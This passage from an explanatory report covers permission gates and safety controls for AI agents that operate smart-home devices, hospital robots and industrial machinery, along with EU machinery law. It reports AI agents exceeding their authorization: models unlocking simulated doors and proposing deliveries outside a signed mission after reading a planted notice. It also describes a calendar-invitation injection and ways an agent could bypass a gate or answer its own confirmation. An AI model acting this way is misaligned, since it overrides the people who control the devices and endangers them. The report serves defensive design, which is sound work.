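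None of these documents and forum posts reports a burglary, fire or injury caused by an agent using Home Assistant. They also contain no count of agents' commands or mistakes, so the lack of reported harm is poor evidence that the defaults are safe. In door-lock tests by Zhan and colleagues, models usually unlocked a simulated door without authorization. Those results are better evidence, and they support putting a check outside the model.

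### Mesa-core: rules for each device

In June 2026 a developer announced a software library for such checks in a forum post, *Mesa-core*. An MCP server passes the library a device, an action and the device's current state, and the library returns a decision with a reason. The library does not communicate with Home Assistant itself, so the MCP server has to enforce the decision. An agent that also has a connection to Home Assistant's own server could bypass the library.

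Each entity has one of four modes: act freely, ask first, read-only or never. By default, the agent can control lights freely, locks and alarm panels are off-limits, and the agent must ask before controlling anything else. This means it must ask before operating heaters and garage doors, but also fans and televisions, which the owner has to switch to "act freely" to avoid repeated prompts.

The owner can write rules for one entity, a room or a whole category. The strictest applicable rule wins, and the library blocks anything it cannot verify. Rules can depend on the time, such as one that caps a speaker's volume after 10 p.m. or keeps the blinds closed before sunrise. The owner can also describe side effects, which would help with a script that unlocks a door.

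When a device is set to "ask first", the library returns a confirmation challenge for a person to answer. The server has to make sure that the answer comes from a person. If the agent can answer it, the challenge is no stronger than the `confirm=True` argument of the oscilloscope server.

An agent can also look up a device's rules before it acts, so it doesn't have to learn them by being refused. The library still has to check each action, because an answer from 9:59 p.m. may be wrong at 10:01.

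In a test reported in the post, ATM, a server with Mesa-core, blocked 100% of actions on off-limits devices, while servers without Mesa-core blocked 10–16%. The same GitHub account publishes Mesa-core and the test's summary. The result shows that the library enforces its rules, but the comparison is uneven if the other servers had no such rules. The post doesn't give the number of attempts or the share of useful commands that ATM blocked.

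*Advanced Token Management (ATM)* describes a system that takes the opposite approach to Home Assistant's own server. Every new access token starts with no permissions, and the owner adds them by category, device or entity. The owner can also turn on a pass-through mode that gives a token full access.

There is little sign that many households have adopted Mesa-core. A listing on Home Assistant's forum showed its announcement with 61 views and no replies.

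### Selora: roles for each person

Selora Homes sells systems built on Home Assistant, including an assistant called Selora AI that refuses commands such as "open locks" from everyone. The company's *RBAC Selora AI and MCP* describes this as too blunt, because a parent should be able to do things that a child or guest should not.

The proposal would give each member of the household a role, such as read-only, restricted, standard or full access. The server would enforce the roles, since a user could bypass a check that runs in the browser. The same limits would apply to outside agents that connect through MCP.

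This is a design document, and Selora Homes' *Roadmap* describes its entries as planned features and improvements. The company has already released a narrower feature, access tokens that can be read-only, administrative or limited to chosen tools, and that can expire (Selora Homes, 2026). An owner could give each person's app a different token, but a token identifies the app, not the person using it.

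The proposal leaves that problem open. Its developers list three undecided questions: how to identify each person, whether roles should apply to devices, rooms or capabilities, and what role an unidentified guest should have. Identifying people is hard with a speaker in the kitchen, because anyone in the room can talk to it. Giving an unidentified voice the lowest role is cautious, but then the parents lose their permissions whenever the speaker fails to recognize them.

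Even with perfect identification, text planted in a calendar invitation could make a parent's agent ask to unlock the front door, with the parent's full access. Requiring a person to confirm before the door unlocks would still catch the request.

People want different permissions for different users. As of May 2026, a request to build role-based access into Home Assistant had 278 replies and 42,783 views on the Home Assistant forum. Those figures measure interest in roles generally, not only for agents.

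### One command, six answers

Suppose a family combines Mesa-core's rules for devices and hours with Selora's roles. Neither project offers the whole combination, and the rules here are illustrative:

- Anyone may open the living-room blind, but not before sunrise.
- The garage door opens only after a parent confirms.
- Guests may not open the garage door.
- Nobody may open the garage door through the agent between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m.

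Each person gives the agent the same command, "open it":

| Person | Device | Time | Answer | Deciding rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child | Blind | 4 p.m. | Opens | None stands in the way |
| Child | Blind | 5 a.m., before sunrise | Refused | Sunrise |
| Child | Garage door | 4 p.m. | A parent has to confirm | Device |
| Guest | Garage door | 4 p.m. | Refused | Role |
| Parent | Garage door | 4 p.m. | The parent has to confirm | Device |
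| Parent | Garage door | 11:30 p.m. | Refused | Night |

The gate can calculate each answer by scoring "allow" as 0, "ask" as 1 and "refuse" as 2, and taking the highest score among the rules that apply. For the parent at 11:30 p.m., the device rule scores 1, the role 0 and the night rule 2, so the answer is

max(1, 0, 2) = 2, or "refuse".

The night rule also stops a parent who comes home from a late shift from opening the garage. Adding a rule that parents may open it at any hour changes nothing, because that rule scores 0 and the system still applies the strictest rule. The family has to change the night rule from "refuse" to "ask". The parent can then confirm at 11:30 p.m., and the system still blocks guests because of their role.

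The gate also has to apply the rules again after a confirmation. Suppose the family keeps the original night rule, a child asks at 4 p.m. to open the garage door, and the parent doesn't see the confirmation request until 11:15 p.m. If the gate accepted the late "yes" without checking the rules again, it would open the garage at night, hours after the child had come inside. The request should also expire after a few minutes.

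## Robots and industrial plants: two separate checks, and what happens when permission is withdrawn

The family's gate uses one score to judge both whether this person may give the command and whether the door may open at this hour. A robot in a hospital or factory needs separate checks for authority and safety, because someone with full authority can ask for something dangerous, and an action can be safe even if nobody with authority asked for it.

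*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a hospital delivery robot. An operator sends it to Station 101 with a package of medicine. On the way, its camera reads a printed notice that Station 101 is closed and that packages should go to Station 103. The notice may be genuine, out of date or a trick. The agent accepts it and plans a route to Station 103. The corridor is clear and the speed is within limits, so the route passes a safety check, but the medicine is going to the wrong place.

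### One gate for authority and one for safety

AuthGuard-R turns the operator's request into a "mission", a structured record of the robot, the permitted actions, objects and areas, the numerical limits and the expiry time. A language model may help draft this record, but the operator must confirm it and sign it with a cryptographic key. Any later change invalidates the signature.

Each action then goes through these steps:

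1. The agent proposes an action, such as carrying the package to Station 103.
2. The software puts the proposal into a standard form and labels the source of each value. Here the destination came from the camera. If a required value is missing or ambiguous, the software rejects the proposal instead of guessing.
3. The authority gate compares the proposal with the signed mission. It also checks that the mission is still active and belongs to this robot. Camera text may describe the corridor, but it cannot change the destination, so the gate refuses.
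4. An independent safety gate checks whether the action is physically acceptable at that moment.
5. The robot's controller acts only if both gates allow the action.

A refusal from one gate calls for a different remedy than a refusal from the other:

| Proposed delivery | Authority | Safety | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Station 101, clear corridor | Allow | Allow | Nothing needs to change |
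| Station 103, clear corridor | Refuse | Allow | The operator signs a new mission |
| Station 101, patient in the way | Allow | Refuse | The patient moves, or the robot takes another permitted route |
| Station 103, patient in the way | Refuse | Refuse | Both of these |

If the robot reported only "refused", a supervisor might respond to a blocked corridor by signing a broader mission, which would do nothing about the patient. If Station 101 really is closed, the operator can sign a new mission for Station 103, which the gate will accept.

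Riskier actions can require more signatures. In the scheme's examples, one operator is enough for a public corridor, a restricted area also needs a supervisor, and disabling a safety interlock needs several people from a fixed group.

### What the tests of AuthGuard-R cover

Chepuri and Srivastava first wrote 11 actions that were physically safe but outside the signed mission, and seven legitimate ones. The safety gate alone allowed all 11. With both gates, the system blocked all 11 and allowed all seven legitimate ones. Because they chose the 11 actions so that the safety gate would pass them, the test shows that a safety gate can allow actions outside the mission, but not how often this matters.

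They then ran 240 trials with live models, in which untrusted information contradicted the mission. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 proposed an unauthorized action in 23 of its 120 trials, and the openly downloadable Qwen2.5 7B did so in 86 of 120. The authority gate rejected all 109. Both models are small and well behind the current best. As in the door-lock tests, the gate's rejection rate should therefore carry over to newer agents better than the rate of unauthorized proposals.

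There is much less evidence about how often the system wrongly blocks work. The prototype allowed seven legitimate actions in a row, but by the same calculation as for the six faults at Carnegie Mellon, a system that refuses up to 35% of legitimate work could plausibly do the same. The prototype also handled only written descriptions of actions. Chepuri and Srivastava have not yet connected it to a robot simulator or to ROS 2, a widely used software framework for robots.

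In one early trial, a mission mistakenly omitted the condition that the robot could return to its base only when a trusted reading showed a low battery, so the gate allowed the return. After Chepuri and Srivastava added the condition, the gate rejected the same action. Checking a mission's signature confirms who approved it but doesn't detect missing conditions.

A wrong position reading would cause a similar failure. If the robot's positioning system reports Room 101 while the robot is in Room 103, the authority gate will approve a delivery to the wrong room.

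### Withdrawing permission in the middle of an action

AuthGuard-R refuses ordinary actions once a mission has expired or somebody has revoked it. This rule limits what the robot may start next, but doesn't determine what happens to a load it is already carrying. Abhinandan Gill-Lakhowal addresses this problem in *Physical AI Safety*, a November 2026 article in the trade magazine Automation World. The article is about industrial robots, and is separate from the forum proposal on labels for household devices that has the same main title.

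A gate can change a stored permission in one indivisible step. Gill-Lakhowal points out that physical actions are not indivisible, and that stopping one midway can create its own risks. Automation teams therefore need to define an approved exit state for each operation, which is the condition the equipment should end up in if permission is withdrawn partway through.

Cutting the power is the simplest response when permission is withdrawn, but it can make a robot drop what it is holding. A vacuum gripper holds objects by suction, and according to a Robotiq manual reposted on manuals.online, the effect of an emergency stop depends on the gripper's wiring. If the gripper draws power through the connector on the robot's arm, the stop cuts that power, the suction fades and the object falls. If it draws power from the robot's controller, it keeps regulating the suction and holds the object.

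Stopping the motors separately can also disturb a load. SEW-Eurodrive's *Termination scenarios for a job* describes a machine that moves loads with a telescoping arm and belts. If one axis loses its "enable" signal, in effect its permission to move, it stops independently of the others. The load can shift during an emergency stop, so the company tells users to set the arm and belts to brake at the same rate.

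In a chemical plant, the greater danger may be that cooling stops. Suppose a reaction gives off 20 kilowatts of heat in a vessel whose contents warm up like 100 kilograms of water. Without the cooling pump, the temperature rises by

20 / (100 × 4.2) ≈ 0.048 °C per second,

or nearly 3 °C a minute. Starting from 70 °C, the contents would reach 100 °C in about 10 minutes, and sooner if the reaction speeds up as it warms. A better exit state would be to stop adding ingredients and leave the pump running.

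Many plants already have some exit states. PackML defines standard states for packaging machines, ISA-88 is a standard for batch processes, and engineers choose whether a valve opens or closes when it loses power. Gill-Lakhowal advises teams to check what these cover, because a withdrawn permission is different from a fault or a hazard. After a fault, a robot may be unable to move safely, and if a person is in its path, it may have no time to put down its load. When a supervisor ends a job early, the robot still works and nobody is in danger, so it can usually take a few seconds to put the load down.

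### A part held over a conveyor

In a hypothetical example, a robot uses a vacuum gripper to carry a 5-kilogram metal part across a moving conveyor to a rack. The robot lifts the part in 1 second, crosses the conveyor in 3 seconds and lowers the part into the rack in 2 seconds. A supervisor withdraws the agent's permission 2.5 seconds into this movement, when the part is 80 centimeters above the belt.

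If the robot stops immediately, the arm will probably stay where it is. ABB's robots, for example, have mechanical brakes that hold the arm in position while the motors are off. But if the gripper also loses power, the part it is holding falls and hits the belt at about 4 meters per second. If the gripper keeps its power, the part hangs until somebody comes, and a tall box on the conveyor may run into it.

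**Finish the step.** The part is in the rack 3.5 seconds later, which is the best outcome if the supervisor only wanted to end the shift, but a bad one if the supervisor withdrew permission because the part doesn't belong in that rack. The rule also needs a fixed definition of a "step", because an agent that can define the step as emptying the whole pallet could keep working for an hour after losing permission.

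**Move to a holding position.** The robot takes 2 seconds to swing back and set the part on a tray beside the conveyor. The part is then safe even if the suction fails, and it has not been placed in the rack. However, the tray must be empty and the path to it clear. The robot also has to move after the agent has lost its permission, so this movement should be a fixed program in the robot's controller that the agent cannot edit.

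No single choice is right for the whole movement. A reasonable set of approved exits might be:

| When permission ends | Exit |
|---|---|
| Before the gripper touches the part | Stop |
| During the lift | Lower the part back to where it was |
| Over the conveyor | Move to the holding tray |
| While lowering the part into the rack | Finish, then stop |

If a person steps into the robot's path, none of these exits should delay the protective stop. Keeping the gripper on a separate supply lets the robot stop at once without dropping the part.

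Gill-Lakhowal recommends testing such a plan by withdrawing authorization at random points and comparing what happens with the approved exit. Random tests can take a while to find a brief problem. Suppose the robot drops the part only if permission ends during the 0.3 seconds in which the gripper is letting go. That is 5% of the 6-second movement, so 20 random trials would hit it with a probability of

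1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%,

and reaching 95% would take 59 trials. It makes sense to add deliberate tests at each change from one phase to the next, with a foam part in the gripper.

The team should also measure how long a withdrawal of permission takes to reach the motors. At 1 meter per second, a half-second delay lets the arm travel 50 centimeters before it begins to brake. If the gate checks permission only when a command starts, the delay can last until the command finishes. Gill-Lakhowal wants teams to document this delay, along with who approved the exit and what authority existed throughout the action.

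### Commands that need no permission

Suppose an agent is filling a 200-liter tank at 25 liters a minute, and its permission to use the valve ends when the tank holds 150 liters. If the gate now refuses every valve command, including "close valve", the tank overflows in

(200 − 150) / 25 = 2 minutes.

The gate has worked as configured, but the floor is covered in water. As with the vent valve in the vacuum chamber, the agent should need permission to open the valve but not to close it.

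AuthGuard-R blocks ordinary actions whenever a signature, a clock or the gate fails, but a separate policy can still allow a small set of emergency actions: stopping movement, releasing a dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position and asking a person for help. The agent should also still be able to read the equipment's state, so that it can report it to that person.

These emergency actions need narrow conditions. A gripper should release if it is squeezing somebody's hand, but not if it is holding a part over a conveyor. Closing a fuel valve usually makes a plant safer, but closing a cooling-water valve can make it more dangerous. The list has to name each device and the direction it may move, and only somebody who knows the plant can write it.

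The controller should close the filling valve by itself when the agent's permission ends. The agent may have lost its permission because it crashed or lost its connection, and in that case it can't send any of these commands, even if they are left open to it. The agent's own "close" command is a backup.

A stop that needs no permission has drawbacks too. Chepuri and Srivastava note that false warnings could keep a robot idle without making it do anything unsafe. Too many stops can also create hazards. The University of York describes tests of robots sharing a workspace with people, in which the most dangerous situations arose during and after emergency states triggered by conservative safety rules. Most of those emergencies followed harmless encounters. The same rules were restrictive enough that the hazards could not injure anyone, so the results support tuning the triggers rather than removing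 the stop.

Universal Robots' *Preventive Measures* forbids automatic resets after a robot stops, and a user has to resume the work deliberately. An agent should therefore be able to stop a robot without permission but not to clear the stop. Otherwise it could keep resetting a fault without anyone looking for the cause, as the Therac-25's operator did by pressing "P".

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, makes a similar exception for stopping. When a machine has more than one control position, using one must lock out the others, except for their stop controls and emergency stops. A laboratory or factory that makes permissions mutually exclusive can copy this rule directly.

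### Protective systems that work without the gate

A light curtain stops a press when a hand breaks its beam, and a relief valve opens when the pressure in a vessel gets too high. Protective systems like these must keep people safe even when the agent sends the worst possible command and the gate lets it through. Certification means that someone has assessed the system against defined safety requirements. For some types of system, the assessor must be an independent body.

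AI agents make it more important to enforce limits at the equipment itself, the last line of protection. In October 2026, the consulting firm Booz Allen found that AI agents could move physical equipment in an isolated industrial test lab (Townsend, 2026, *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*).

Two layers help a great deal only if they fail independently. Suppose the gate passes one harmful command in 1,000 and the protective system fails to stop one in 10,000. If the failures are independent, a harmful command gets through both with a probability of

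1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 10 million.

Now suppose both layers rely on the same position sensor, and one in 10,000 of its readings is falsely safe. Each such reading defeats both layers, so at least one harmful command in 10,000 gets through, about 1,000 times as many as before. The protective system therefore needs its own sensor and its own way of stopping the machine.

The Machinery Regulation contains a detailed example of such a design, the interlocked guard around a dangerous machine, which applies deny by default in hardware. Opening the guard must stop the machine. If a person could reach the moving parts before they stop, the guard must stay locked until the danger is over. If a component of the guard is missing or fails, the machine must stop or be unable to start.

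Protective systems depend on their settings too. ABB's safety controller can stop all movement when the force on a robot's tool exceeds a limit, but only if somebody has configured a stop action. The menu for that setting also includes "NoStop", so an agent should have no access to the menu.

A protective system also detects only a narrow range of problems. A light curtain can detect a hand, but not whether the robot is carrying the right medicine. In Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, the researcher Alexander Robey explains that shutting down at fixed limits was often enough when engineers could anticipate most risks. Robey thinks robots that respond to many kinds of input need more layers. The authority gate and the safety gate are two such layers, and they can be more particular because people's lives do not depend on them.

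### What EU law requires from 20 January 2027

The Machinery Regulation replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. It covers machinery that companies sell or put into service in the European Union, and machines already on the market under the old rules can stay there. For safety functions that use machine learning, the legal text contains several requirements:

- **Independent assessment.** This applies to safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and to systems of that kind built into a machine. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, confirms that a third party must assess them.
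- **Foreseeable changes in behavior.** The manufacturer's risk assessment has to include hazards that may appear as the system evolves.
- **A bounded task.** The control system of a self-evolving machine designed for some autonomy must not let it act outside its "defined task and movement space". People must be able to correct the machine at all times.
- **Fixed limits.** Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules if the change could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.
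- **Records.** Software-based safety systems in such machines must record data about their safety decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. For all machines, logs of interventions and safety-software versions must cover five years.

Under more general rules that apply to every machine, losing power or a network connection must not create a hazard, and manufacturers must pay particular attention to keeping held pieces from falling. A vacuum gripper that drops its load over people when the power fails would probably not comply.

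Under the European Union's Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery. The European Commission must now write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* criticizes the move because a failure of these systems can kill or seriously injure workers. The move doesn't by itself cause a delay, because the AI Act's own requirements for AI in such products would also have started only in August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) points out that whether the move weakens protection depends on the text the Commission writes. Until the new requirements take effect, the regulation's existing safety requirements apply in full.

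### Whether a permission gate is a safety component

The Next Web suggested that a Model Hardware Standard file limiting a robot arm's speed may be a regulated safety component. The legal text supports this in part. A safety component can be software, but it must meet four conditions: its purpose is a safety function, a company sells or supplies it separately, its failure would endanger people, and the machine could work without it or with an ordinary substitute.

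The regulation does not mention agents' permission gates, so the following classifications are interpretations:

| Gate | Likely status |
|---|---|
| Voltage cap that protects a circuit board | Not a safety component, because its failure endangers the board and not a person |
| Authority gate that checks a delivery's destination | Usually not, unless a wrong destination could injure somebody |
| Fixed speed limit, sold separately, that people near the arm rely on | Probably a safety component, but without machine learning |
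| Camera model, sold separately, that stops the arm when it detects a person | A safety component, with compulsory independent assessment if it counts as "self-evolving" |

The third row is closest to The Next Web's example. The regulation lists "software ensuring safety functions" among safety components, so a fixed speed limit can qualify as one. But because the limit doesn't learn, it falls outside the machine-learning category for which independent assessment is compulsory.

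The last row depends on the disputed term "self-evolving", which the legal text does not define. A vision model that the manufacturer trained and then froze no longer evolves in the ordinary sense. The consultancy Cristal Standards (2025) argues that it still counts, because the unpredictability that worries regulators comes from the training. This is one firm's reading, so a manufacturer who plans to use a frozen model to detect people should settle the question with an assessment body before building the product.

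A gate built into a robot is not a separate safety component, but the robot as a whole must still meet the requirements for control systems. A company that builds a machine for its own use counts as the manufacturer, so it must meet those requirements too.

Much of the laboratory equipment in the earlier cases is probably outside the regulation, which exempts machinery "specially designed and constructed for research purposes for temporary use in laboratories". A bench power supply is not machinery, because it has no moving parts that work together for a task. An industrial arm that a laboratory buys from a catalog is harder to exempt, because nobody designed it specially for research.

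A manufacturer can limit the gate's legal role by never relying on it to keep people safe. If a certified speed monitor in the robot stops the arm whenever it moves too fast near a person, a mistake in the gate may ruin a part or waste a night's work, but it should not injure anyone. As agents change, the manufacturer can then update the gate without modifying the certified system.
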